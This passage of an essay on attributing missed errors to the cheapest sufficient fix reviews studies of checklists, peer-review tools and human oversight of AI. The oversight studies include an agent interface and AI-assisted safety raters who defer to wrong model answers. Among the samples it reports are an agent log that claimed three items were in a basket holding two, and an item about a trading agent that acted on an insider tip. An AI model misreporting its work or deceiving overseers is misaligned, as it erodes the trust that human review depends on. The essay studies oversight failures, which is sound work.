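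An investigator who has just learned that a patient had a collapsed lung, and sees "collapsed lung" on a checklist the doctor didn't use, will naturally think the checklist would have prevented the mistake. It might have for that patient, but an investigator reasoning this way would never think of the patients whose diseases are missing from the list.

In the prompt group, 69% of the students' lists included the right diagnosis, but only 53% of the final answers were correct. So in at least a third of the errors, the student had thought of the right answer and then chosen another, which a reminder to consider more possibilities can't do much to prevent.

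Students whose checklist left out the answer spent 81 seconds longer on each patient than students with no help and were about ten points more confident, but they were no more accurate. The experiment didn't assign extra time separately, so it doesn't test whether more time alone would fix errors.

### A reporting tool and an interface for checking agents

The most impressive figures come from a tool for peer reviewers. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested COBPeer, a website that takes a reviewer through what a report of a clinical trial should contain. They recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed such a report. After a training module, each used COBPeer to check one real manuscript in nine respects, such as whether it explained how the patients were randomised. Experienced reviewers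 supplied the correct answers. The junior researchers got 6.39 out of nine right, compared with 5.03 for the journals' own reviewers of the same manuscripts. (Tossing a coin would average 4.5.)

| Problem | Reviewers | Reported when present | Reported when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting | Usual reviewers | 20% | 23% |
| Incomplete reporting | Juniors with COBPeer | 86% | 39% |
| Switched main outcome | Usual reviewers | 11% | 2% |
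| Switched main outcome | Juniors with COBPeer | 61% | 23% |

(A manuscript has a switched main outcome when the result it presents as most important isn't the one the researchers registered in advance.)

If the two kinds of review were otherwise alike, the change would have prevented at least 82% of the misses of incomplete reporting and 56% of the missed switches. But Chauvin and colleagues did not assign the tool at random, and the juniors differed from the usual reviewers in who they were, what training they had just received, which tool they used and what they had to do. The change was therefore very fat-handed. It doesn't show that a lack of software caused the usual reviewers' misses, because a plain request to check these nine things might have worked as well as the software.

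The usual reviewers may not have tried to check the reporting. They raised concerns slightly less often about incomplete sections than about complete ones, as one would expect if their comments were about something else. When a reviewer raised no concern about a section, Chauvin and colleagues counted this as a judgement that the section was complete, but a reviewer focused on the statistics may never have made that judgement.

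A 30% cap on false alarms would rule out this tool as a fix for missed cases of incomplete reporting, despite its high catch rate. The false alarms arise partly because the tool counts a section as incomplete if any required detail is missing, while the experienced reviewers did so only if the gap would be a real obstacle to someone using the trial's results. A more lenient rule might produce fewer false alarms but also catch fewer errors.

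Juniors with the tool flagged outcomes as switched much more often than usual reviewers did, whether or not the outcomes had been switched. Usual reviewers were about five times as likely to flag an outcome that had been switched as one that hadn't, while the juniors were less than three times as likely. The juniors may therefore have caught more switches partly because they were more willing to object.

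An interface for checking AI agents had the opposite problem. It sped people up without clearly helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first, participants had the agent's usual log of its steps and missed small errors. When they asked the agent to compare the price of annual aquarium passes for a family with that of daily tickets, the final answer was wrong in ten of 12 attempts. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes, read in the log that all three items were in the basket, and believed it, though the basket contained only two.

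The researchers then built an interface that lists what the task requires and what the agent has assumed. In the final study, participants using it found errors faster by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy improved by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. Participants who missed an error with the new interface were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old display.

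Twelve people are too few to show that the interface doesn't help, but these figures don't support blaming a missed error on its absence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also noticed that participants who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. In their second study, which compared three designs, participants had found the fewest errors with a flowchart of that process. Making an agent's process easier to follow may therefore make people more likely to accept its wrong answers.

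### Suggested answers and ready-made subtasks

The largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), tested help from AI. Its 416 paid raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, deciding, for example, whether an AI assistant had been deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

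Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short argument. The answers were in random order, and raters couldn't see which one the model preferred. A third group worked through subtasks from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which split each item into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

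Overall accuracy barely moved, but that hides two large changes in opposite directions. (The figures for items the AI got right follow from other numbers in the paper.)

| Condition | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (scored against Sonnet) | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
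| Alone (scored against Gemini) | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

On items Gemini got right, its subtasks would have prevented at least half of the errors that raters made alone. On items it got wrong, the subtasks led raters to miss at least 40% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, and for Sonnet's suggestions the figure was at least 44%. Evaluators who oversee an AI system are needed for the items it gets wrong.

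The definition gives very different results depending on which items an investigator counts. For an error on an item where Gemini was right, the missing subtasks could count as the cause at a threshold of 50%. But this is another case of hindsight, because no team knows beforehand where the AI will be right. Across all items, the subtasks would have prevented as few as 5% of the errors, and the suggested answers might have prevented none.

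Shi and colleagues say that these comparisons don't identify the effect of the assistance. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the raters who worked alone may have been different people from those who had AI help. However, if the raters with AI help had just been worse raters, they should have done worse both on items the AI got right and on items it got wrong. Instead, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, which is what we would expect if they were deferring to it.

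Raters who saw suggested answers often had the correct one among them. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was correct, raters who picked a suggestion chose the correct one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user would prefer. In one case, a trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and told its manager that the tip had played a part. The correct answer was that this message was not deceptive, and all three raters who worked alone gave that answer. The three who saw Sonnet's suggestions all called the message deceptive, but they were less confident than the raters who worked alone, so they seem to have gone along with the suggestions despite having doubts.

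The subtasks did not test decomposition on its own, because they also gave raters the AI's answers. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers, and in most sessions it left none for the rater, so the raters were mainly checking the AI's conclusions. In another case, raters had to choose between two replies to a user who worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. In the subtasks, Gemini had already answered which reply gave more empathetic validation and which was better overall. All three raters with subtasks agreed with Gemini, while all three who worked alone correctly chose the other reply. The raters with subtasks also took up to 347 seconds, compared with at most 80 for those working alone.

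Splitting a question can go wrong even when the AI knows the answer. One item asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a certain number of years from those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only the subtasks. Each subtask started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and they led to three different wrong directors. Shi and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which subtasks failed on deception because they drew attention to the topic of a conversation rather than to whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Subtasks written by someone who stayed focused on suspicious behavior might do much better, but these results provide little evidence about that.

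The effects varied a lot with the type of work. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions about when to treat groups of people differently. Suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on factual questions, perhaps because Sonnet couldn't search the web when it made them. A team that used either figure to estimate how assistance would have changed its own reviews could be badly wrong.

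A second AI can be a worse evaluator than a person even when it is more accurate. Both models were slightly more accurate than the raters, but when Sonnet was wrong, raters working alone corrected it more often than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. The two models tend to make the same mistakes. The best replacement for an evaluator who missed an error is someone likely to be right about that kind of error, even if someone else has a higher overall score.

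Shi and colleagues found and corrected two data-handling problems that affected even the direction of these effects. At first, some items had about seven answers from raters working alone and only three from raters with help. More votes make a group more accurate, so the imbalance alone made the assistance look harmful where it wasn't. On the cultural questions, the software then discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none of the assisted ones. This produced most of the apparent benefit of the subtasks. Someone who only imagines what a fix would have done has no data in which to find such mistakes.

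### Arguments for both sides

Since people defer to a model that gives one answer, it might help to show them its arguments for both possible answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people and questions that were hard for anyone without specialist knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 75% of the questions right, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Everyone could talk to the model before answering, but a random half first had to read its arguments for each answer.

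Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. If a model is right three times out of four, a nine-point gain on the questions it gets wrong would be cancelled by a three-point loss on the ones it gets right. That result might still be useful to someone whose job is to catch the model's errors. Because the researchers assigned the arguments at random, this is better evidence about deference than Shi and colleagues' comparison.

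The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Sonnet's suggestions also put alternatives in front of people and made them worse at correcting the AI, but Shi and colleagues compared their raters with people who had no AI help. Everyone in this experiment talked to the model, so the arguments may only have undone some of the harm of hearing its view. If so, it would be misleading to call the missing arguments the cause of a miss, since keeping the model's answer from the evaluator might have worked as well with less effort.

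In a second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but this gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This is a reason not to assume that an evaluator with more time and a search engine would have caught an error.

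Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people who talked to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. As with the residents' diagnoses, harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that a simple strategy of answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest may explain some of people's improvement. That benefit depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, so it shrinks as models improve.

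### How much an untested fix explains

Most of these fixes would have sounded convincing in a report on a missed error, because a fix that doesn't work can sound as sensible as one that does until someone tries it. The evidence is that training referees and having doctors list the alternatives bring little or no benefit, and giving raters an AI assistant came with new misses. Some simple changes do work, such as adding a statistician or telling code reviewers to think about security.

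An investigator's judgement that a fix would have caught the error is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that one in four proposed fixes would have worked, and that investigators, who know what the error was, endorse 90% of those and 60% of the rest. Out of 400 proposed fixes, they endorse 90 that would have worked and 180 that wouldn't, so their endorsement raises the chance that a fix would have worked from 25% to only 33%. These numbers are invented, but endorsement is weak evidence whenever an investigator also endorses most of the fixes that would have failed.

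An evaluator has to apply a fix to everything they review, without knowing where the errors are, whereas the investigator imagines it acting on one known error. The fix also changes what the evaluator reads and whom they believe. For example, a checklist can lead a student towards the diagnoses printed on it, and an assistant can persuade a rater to abandon a correct answer. A team that can't run a trial can still write "untested" beside the fix it names as the cause, and check whether the same kind of error keeps getting through after adopting the fix.

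## Ranking fixes by cost and spending an oversight budget

The cause of a miss is defined by the cheapest fix that would have led to a catch, so an investigator needs to know the cost of every fix and have evidence that it works. A team usually knows what it pays for software and for an hour of a reviewer's time, but several other costs never appear on an invoice. Leaving one out can change which fix looks cheapest, and therefore which cause the investigator assigns to the miss.

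### What a fix costs

Evaluator time is often the largest cost. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) estimates this cost for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. From October 2027, a state must pay part of the benefits itself if its overpayments and underpayments come to 6% or more of the total. States therefore want experienced staff to check cases before payment, but they can't check every case.

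The simulation compares two ways of directing those checks. A statistical model can rank cases by risk, so that reviewers search the riskiest ones first, or an AI system can read each file and flag particular discrepancies. Chohlas-Wood assumes that searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and finds the errors there half the time. Checking a flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags point to a real error, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those errors. Reviewers therefore spend an average of 5 / (0.8 × 0.8), or about eight minutes, per error corrected through a flag. If one search in ten covers a part that contains an error (an invented figure), they spend an average of 10 / (0.1 × 0.5), or 200 minutes, per successful search. At the 30 dollars an hour that a state would pay after federal reimbursement, each error corrected through a flag costs about four dollars, and each successful search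 costs 100 dollars.

A state can also combine the risk model with AI flags. In the 25 places where the risk model reaches the target with or without the flags, using it alone typically costs about seven times as much as the combination. But AI flags alone reach the target in only 19 of the 27 places that start at or above 6%, because they can't reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned. That count of 19 could be anywhere from 14 to 27 depending on which errors the AI is assumed to detect, so a reliable price per correction requires accurate catch rates.

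False alarms annoy people and cost money. In the earlier invented table for the MD5 reviewer, the scanner adds five false alarms per hundred correct changes. If a programmer earning 60 dollars an hour needs 20 minutes to deal with each one, they add about a dollar per review to the scanner's price of eight dollars. The cap on false alarms is still useful because programmers who receive too many may start to ignore the real ones, and that harm is hard to express in dollars.

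The harm from delay is harder to estimate because it depends on the work. A two-day wait for a specialist's reply does little harm if the change isn't urgent, but a great deal if the change fixes a flaw that thieves are already using. The lack of a specialist could therefore be the cause of a miss in a routine change but not in an urgent one.

An investigator who ranks fixes by cost should also say whose costs the ranking includes. Journals don't pay most referees, so another hour of reading takes up the referee's time without adding to the journal's expenses. If the ranking counts only the journal's spending, more reading will look like the cheapest fix for any miss it would have prevented. Similarly, Chohlas-Wood warns that extra checks could delay benefits or lead to burdensome requests for documents, but the simulation counts only what the state pays for reviewers' time.

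### The same miss in a small project and a large one

Some fixes cost money once, and others cost money every time. If *S* is the one-off cost of a fix, *N* the number of items it covers and *v* the cost for each item, then the cost per item is

*c* = *S*/*N* + *v*.

Suppose a reviewer would have caught an error with either a training course that takes 2,000 minutes of staff time or ten extra minutes per item. The course takes 40 minutes per item in a project with 50 items and two minutes per item in a project with 1,000. The two fixes take the same amount of time at 200 items. The cause of the miss is therefore a lack of time in smaller projects and a lack of training in larger ones, even if the reviewer, the error and the effect of each fix are the same.

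This has the odd consequence that a decision made after a miss can determine its cause. Suppose the miss happens in March, on the project's 150th item. If the project closes in April after 180 items, the course would have taken 11 minutes per item, so the cause is the missing ten minutes. If the client renews the contract in June and the project reaches 1,000 items, the cause is the missing course. To avoid this, the investigator can use the number of items the team expected when it could still have scheduled the course, which also follows the rule against hindsight.

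Training usually has to be repeated because people forget what they learned or leave, so *N* should count only the items that the team reviews before repeating the course. If the team has to repeat it every 150 items, the course never becomes cheaper than the extra ten minutes, however large the project. For SNAP, by contrast, Chohlas-Wood leaves out the cost of building and installing the AI system because it is a one-time cost. That may be reasonable for California, but the cost matters more for a state with few cases.

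### What a designer gains

Labels for failures often don't show what to change. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Anthropic's Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Claude gave 44 of them the existing label "incorrect verification", meaning roughly that a check wrongly passed the work. But the original faults in those 44 runs were of five kinds. In 16 runs, an agent had made something up, and in six others, a garbled handover had given the agents the wrong task. Requiring agents to store a source with every fact might have prevented many of the inventions, but it would not prevent a garbled handover.

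If an investigator traces a missed error to a missing rule, the team knows to try adding that rule. It can then test the diagnosis by planting similar errors and checking whether the verifier catches them. "The verifier reasoned badly" doesn't predict the result of any particular experiment, so no result could show that it's wrong.

People also don't have to agree about how the evaluator thinks. Colleagues who disagree about whether Carl lacked knowledge or reasoned badly can still accept the results of a trial of the card with Ana's rule on it. This is a real advantage when the evaluator is a language model, since researchers disagree about whether words such as "knows" apply to it at all. (Someone still has to think of the card, and ideas about how reviewers think are probably where most candidate fixes come from.)

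### Where a tally of causes misleads

These advantages apply to one miss at a time. A team with a budget has many misses, and it can go badly wrong if it takes the obvious next step of counting how many had each cause and paying to fix the most common causes.

In this invented example, a team has missed 100 errors in a year and is considering three fixes. A standing instruction costs $10,000 a year and would have caught 40 of the errors. An AI critic costs $50,000 a year and would have caught the same 40 plus 30 more. A specialist costs $100,000 a year and would have caught those 70 plus 20 more, and nothing would have caught the last ten.

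By the definition, a missing instruction caused 40 misses, a missing critic 30 and a missing specialist 20, with ten unexplained. The specialist alone would catch all 90 explained errors for 100, but the tally suggests buying all three fixes for 160, which would catch the same 90. Each error is counted only under the cheapest fix that works, so the tally doesn't show that the specialist would also have caught the other 70.

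The tally can also discourage a team from paying for the specialist, because 100 looks like poor value for preventing 20 misses. The team might then buy the instruction and the critic for 60 and catch 70 errors, although the critic alone would catch the same 70 for 50.

How much to spend depends on how much harm a miss does. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi took it as axiomatic that accident law should mainly reduce the sum of what accidents cost and what avoiding them costs (Posner, 2005, *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*). The last three columns of the table give the equivalent sum for the team's misses, in thousands of dollars.

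| Purchase | Price | Errors caught | Total if a miss costs 1 | Total if a miss costs 2 | Total if a miss costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Instruction | 10 | 40 | **70** | 130 | 190 |
| AI critic | 50 | 70 | 80 | **110** | 140 |
| Specialist | 100 | 90 | 110 | 120 | **130** |
| All three | 160 | 90 | 170 | 180 | 190 |

Each of the three fixes is the best purchase at some level of harm, but buying all three never is. If a miss costs 200 dollars, the team should buy nothing, because the instruction would cost 10,000 dollars and prevent 8,000 dollars of harm. Under the definition, the missing instruction would still be the cause of 40 misses, because the definition doesn't take into account whether a fix is worth its price. American courts have a well-known test for whether a precaution is worth its price, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone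 is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose each of the 20 errors that only the specialist would catch costs 10,000 dollars, and every other error costs 1,000. The total is then 110,000 dollars with the specialist and at least 250,000 without one, although the lack of a specialist ranks third in the tally. The ten errors that nothing would have caught could matter more than all the others, but a team that relies on a tally of causes has no reason to look at them.

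The team therefore needs the full table of which fix catches which error, with an estimate of the harm each error does. For a set of purchases *P*, let *q*ᵢ(*P*) be the chance that those fixes together would lead to error *i* being caught, and *h*ᵢ the harm if nobody catches it. If the prices simply add up, the team should choose the *P* that minimises

Σ *c*(*a*) + Σ *h*ᵢ (1 − *q*ᵢ(*P*)),

where the first sum covers the fixes in *P* and the second covers the errors. A computer can check every possible set of seven fixes instantly. The difficult part is estimating *q*ᵢ(*P*), because fixes often fail on the same errors.

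Wang and colleagues' data show how far a tally can differ from the full table. For each failed run, the annotator listed every control that would have reached the fault and marked the most direct one. These are five of the 11 controls.

| Control | Runs where it was the most direct | Runs it would have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 20 | 36 |
| Fixing the terms of the task at the start | 17 | 64 |
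| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 17 | 41 |
| Independent judge | 11 | 70 |
| Human review | 0 | 31 |

Someone who counted only the most direct control for each failure would start with the sources of facts and reach 36 runs, while an independent judge would have reached 70. They would also conclude that human review was useless. Wang and colleagues ranked controls by directness, not cost, but any rule that keeps only one control per failure can mislead in this way.

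Even these totals aren't enough to decide which control to fund second. An independent judge and fixed task terms could together reach from 70 to 95 runs, depending on how much they overlap, which can be determined only from the run-by-run records. The totals are also probably too high. Wang and colleagues say that "would have reached" is a judgement about the record, since they did not rerun any agents with the controls in place.

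### When prices change

Suppose the AI critic's price falls from 50 to 5, below the price of the instruction. The critic catches everything that the instruction does, so it becomes the cheapest sufficient fix for 70 of last year's misses. The tally of causes changes from 40 missing instructions, 30 missing critics and 20 missing specialists to 70 missing critics and 20 missing specialists, even though the misses and the evaluators are the same.

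This is the right result for someone deciding what to buy. At the old price, the specialist was a better purchase than the critic if a miss cost more than 2,500 dollars, but at the new price a miss has to cost more than 4,750 dollars. A team that still blamed missing instructions would be planning with outdated prices.

People can misread the tally as a measure of evaluators' performance. A manager who sees the share of misses attributed to missing instructions fall from 40% to zero might conclude that reviewers have learned to work without instructions, and stop issuing them before the critic is running.

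Collingwood and Dray argued that picking out a single cause always depends on somebody's interests, so the definition's dependence on prices seems to be no special fault. But it does mean that the causes of misses may change from one year to the next only because the team can afford different fixes. Nobody could therefore use such changes to show that evaluators had become more knowledgeable or more careful.

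To compare a country's output in different years, economists value both years' goods at the same prices, so that inflation doesn't look like growth. A team could likewise assign causes to both years' errors using one year's prices and the same menu of fixes. If it has kept the old work, it can run a new AI critic on errors that people missed before the critic existed. This removes the effect of prices, though the mix of causes could still change because the work had become harder.

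### Investigators who stop at what they can fix

Accident investigators already tend to look for causes that they can remove. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding the causes of an accident depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule". Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere.

For *What you find is not always what you fix*, researchers interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from several industries about when they stop looking for causes. The ideal is to find the causes first and then fix them. In practice, many investigations ended at "preventable causes", the level at which a remedy was practical at the time. The researchers found that most of the pressures behind such departures from the ideal resembled the organisational problems that lead to accidents, rather than flawed thinking by the investigators.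 They warn that stopping at preventable causes could make the reports less useful to anyone who wants a broad picture of why accidents happen.

The definition turns this habit into a rule. This at least makes the habit visible, because the investigator has to list the possible fixes and their costs instead of quietly stopping at a convenient one. But the danger the researchers describe remains. If a hundred reports each name a missing checklist, readers won't learn that all hundred reviewers had twice as much work as they could do properly, unless the investigators listed a lighter workload as a possible fix and recorded that it would have worked too.

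Hospitals have tried to reduce their reliance on easy remedies by ranking remedies by strength. *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, reproduces a ranking that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001. Weaker actions, such as training, warnings and new policies, rely on people to remember to do the right thing. Intermediate actions include checklists, software alerts and lighter workloads. Stronger actions include connectors that fit only the right tube. The guide calls for at least one stronger or intermediate action from every investigation, because weaker ones are unlikely to bring lasting improvement on their own.

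IHI's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) applies the ranking to a patient whose chest X-ray needed to be repeated in three months. The hospital sent her home, her own doctor never heard about the result, and she came back a year later with advanced lung cancer. Updating the policy on test results would be a weak action. A stronger one would put such results into the discharge papers automatically and require the doctor to acknowledge them.

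Ranking fixes by cost will often favour weak actions such as updating a policy, which costs almost nothing. A weak action might even pass the definition's test if the investigator measures its effect too early. The code reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment read the security instruction just before a single review, so the experiment did not measure how long the effect lasts. If an instruction leads to a catch 55% of the time on the first day but 20% after six months, its absence is a sufficient cause at a threshold of 50% only for the first few weeks. An investigator should use the catch rate that a fix would settle at and include the cost of the reminders needed to keep it there.

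The evidence for the hospital ranking is thin, however. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* reviewed 11 articles on hospital investigations, and none had comprehensive data on whether the same incidents happened again. In one, local managers rated 84% of 277 actions as having made things better or much better and none as having made them worse, but such ratings are a weak test. It makes sense that a connector that can't fit the wrong tube will keep preventing errors for longer than a memo, but the ranking can't replace measured catch rates. It may be most useful for choosing which fixes to test again after six months.

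The ranking also shows that the definition's list of fixes omits prevention. Having a second person review a calculation counts as a weaker action, while having two nurses do the calculation independently is intermediate. Evaluation is mostly the weaker kind. For the MD5 flaw, the equivalent of the connector would be a programming library that refuses to hash passwords with MD5, so that the error never reaches the reviewer. Such a library isn't a fix under the definition, because it changes neither the evaluator nor the conditions of evaluation. A team that considers only the causes of its misses could therefore spend its whole budget on better checking when prevention would have been cheaper.

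### From the cheapest fix to blame

The closest published precedent for the definition comes from law. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000) reports that Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should single out as the cause of an accident whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, if that cost was less than the accident's. William Landes and Richard Posner went further, claiming that an economic analysis of accidents can largely do without causation. They thought that once we know who should have taken which precaution, calling that person the cause adds nothing.

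A team with the full table can likewise decide which fixes for missed errors to fund without using the word "cause". But it can't fill in the table without asking what each fix would have changed. In a 1918 case that Ben-Shahar describes, the defendant had taken too few precautions against floods, but the flood was so severe that proper precautions would have failed too. Even if those precautions were cheap, failing to take them can't explain the damage.

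Another case Ben-Shahar describes shows that a fix can be the wrong one even if it would have worked. In 1899, a tree fell on a streetcar that was going too fast. At a lower speed the streetcar would not yet have reached the tree, so the accident depended on the speeding, but speeding doesn't make a falling tree more likely to hit a streetcar. Suppose a team assigns reviews in alphabetical order, and the reverse order would have sent the MD5 code to Ana instead of Carl. Reversing the order takes no effort and would have prevented this miss. But it would also send other code to Carl instead of Ana, so the team would catch no more errors overall. This is another reason to require that a fix raise the overall catch rate.

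Wright (1987), in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility*, accuses legal economists of confusing causation with responsibility. Whether careless conduct contributed to an injury is a question about causation, while whether the conduct was careless and whether anything excuses it are separate questions. Wright thinks that people who speak of "the cause" have usually answered all three at once, and that "a cause" is the better phrase for causation alone. Defining the cause of a missed error by its fix can cause the same confusion. "The cause was that the team lead sent no instruction" sounds like an accusation, but it may mean only that an instruction would have been a cheaper fix than a scanner.

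Calabresi wanted to get away from fault altogether. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that a court applying the test would ask only who was best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and to act on the answer, without having to decide whether that party should have avoided this accident. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, treat efficiency as one reason for deciding who bears a cost, alongside the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice. If the cheapest fix is to get more unpaid hours from referees, a journal that adopts it may be efficient but still treat them unfairly.

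In practice the two ideas are hard to keep apart. Pardolesi and Tassone describe a schoolgirl in Italy who was badly hurt when she fell against the glass wall of a gym. In 2003 the Tribunal of Venice held the education authorities liable, partly because it is efficient for the cost to fall on whoever can best control the risk. But the judge also called them negligent, and used the existence of a fix as evidence. Unbreakable glass had appeared only after the accident, and the judge took this as proof that the accident was foreseeable.

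If people expect to be blamed for misses that a simple fix would have prevented, they will be reluctant to suggest such fixes. A team lead who admits that one sentence would have prevented a miss may worry about their next performance review and propose an expensive scanner instead. American federal courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging people from making them.

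The definition can also excuse people who deserve some criticism. If a reviewer approves code without opening the file, and a scanner would have been the cheapest way to catch the error, then the missing scanner is the cause, even though the reviewer may also have done something wrong. IHI separates finding causes from judging individuals by telling investigators not to assign blame and by sending criminal or deliberately unsafe acts to a separate process. A team that reviews code or AI output could do the same, and could write "cheapest sufficient fix" in its reports instead of "the cause".

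## What a successful fix leaves unknown about the evaluator

The main objection to defining the cause of a missed error by its fix is that a fix can work even if its absence didn't cause the error. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Similarly, a reviewer might catch the MD5 flaw with a scanner and miss it without one, but we still wouldn't know what went wrong in the reviewer's thinking.

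### Reasoning from the cure to the disease

Doctors use the term *ex juvantibus*, Latin for "from what helps", for inferring the cause of a disease from its response to treatment. In *Serotonin and Depression*, Lacasse and Leo (2005) use the example of aspirin, which relieves headaches that a lack of aspirin did not cause, to criticise advertisements for SSRI antidepressants. The advertisements suggested that depression may come from a shortage of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, and that the drugs correct this. Nobody had directly shown such a shortage, so people often cited the drugs' success as evidence for it. *A history of metaphorical brain talk in psychiatry* reports that the reply that a headache is not an aspirin-deficiency disease has since become a common phrase.

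The objection doesn't settle whether the drugs work. *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?* argues that they do, and that someone can accept this without accepting any theory of what causes depression. It also suggests that the drugs' success could be some evidence for the serotonin theory.

How strongly a successful treatment supports a diagnosis depends on how often people without the disease also improve. *Emerging dilemmas in the diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease* (Kahrilas, Yadlapati and Roman, 2017) describes a study of 308 patients with troublesome symptoms such as heartburn. Tests found reflux disease in 203 of them. After two weeks on an acid-suppressing drug, 69% of the patients with the disease had responded, but so had 51% of those without it. A patient who responded therefore had a 72% chance of having the disease, compared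 with 66% before taking the drug. Even with the most favourable figure from a review of 15 similar studies, the chance would rise only to 78%.

The drug trial is still useful. By one estimate, trying the drug first saved $348 per patient on tests, and patients who respond well have a reason to keep taking it. Kahrilas and colleagues accept the trial as a way to manage typical symptoms but not as a diagnosis. Similarly, the cheapest sufficient fix can be the right one to choose even though its success is weak evidence about the evaluator.

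Some treatments replace what the patient lacks, as insulin does for someone whose body makes too little of it, while others, like aspirin, work around the problem. The definition doesn't distinguish between the two. A scanner is a good purchase because it would probably work however the MD5 reviewer went wrong, but for the same reason the team can't learn from its success what the reviewer's problem was.

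A defender of the definition could reply that the lack of aspirin is a cause, in Woodward's sense, of the headache persisting at noon, though not of it starting at nine. With a missed error, it is harder to separate what started the problem from what let it persist, because a miss is only the absence of a catch. It can be true that the lack of a scanner caused the miss, but a manager can easily mistake this for an explanation of how the reviewer went wrong.

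### Fixes that do several things at once

Even if a team avoids scanners and tries only changes that seem to supply something the reviewer lacked, such as time, it may still not know what it supplied.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease in their example, and HDL, which prevents it. A person can reach a medium total with high LDL and low HDL, which gives an 80% chance of heart disease, or with low LDL and high HDL, which gives a 10% chance. The rate in the whole population is 48%. So bringing total cholesterol to medium could greatly raise or greatly lower someone's risk, depending on which combination they reach.

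Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value it sets leaves open the values of the underlying causes. They point out that a randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would measure only the effect of whichever diet or drug the researchers happened to use, and another diet could have the opposite effect. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* attributes the problem to the choice of variable, since total cholesterol would be unsuitable as a cause even in a study with no confounding and no random error.

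"More time" has the same fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an extra half hour raises the catch rate for the MD5 flaw from 21% to 60% in an office where reviewers can search the web, but only to 30% in one where they can't. A trial in the first office would correctly show that extra time has a large effect there, but if the second office copied the fix, it would get less than a quarter of the benefit.

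Ambiguity about how an intervention is carried out can be harmless for one outcome but matter for another. In another version of the cholesterol example, every way of reaching a medium total carries the same risk of heart disease, so a patient can use any of them without changing that risk. The choice would still matter for a disease that depends only on HDL. A reviewer might discover that MD5 is unsafe either by working it out or by looking it up, so for that flaw it may not matter how they spend the half hour. For a newly announced vulnerability in a library, only looking it up would help. A team that tested extra time only on the MD5 flaw would not learn about this difference.

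Decomposition is a fat-handed intervention because it not only splits the evaluation into smaller questions but also hints, through those questions, at where the error lies. The hints can make the splitting look more effective than it is. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving another group the same topics as a plain list and asking for one overall verdict. If that group caught just as many errors, the splitting itself added nothing.

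*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026), a paper on testing how AI models reason, recommends keeping each intervention as local as possible and specifying both what it changes and what it preserves. If a tester alters the spatial relation in a puzzle together with the number and layout of the objects, and the model's answer changes, the tester can't easily tell which alteration mattered. Training courses are especially hard to make local because they teach facts and habits together.

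### A biased error that depends on knowledge

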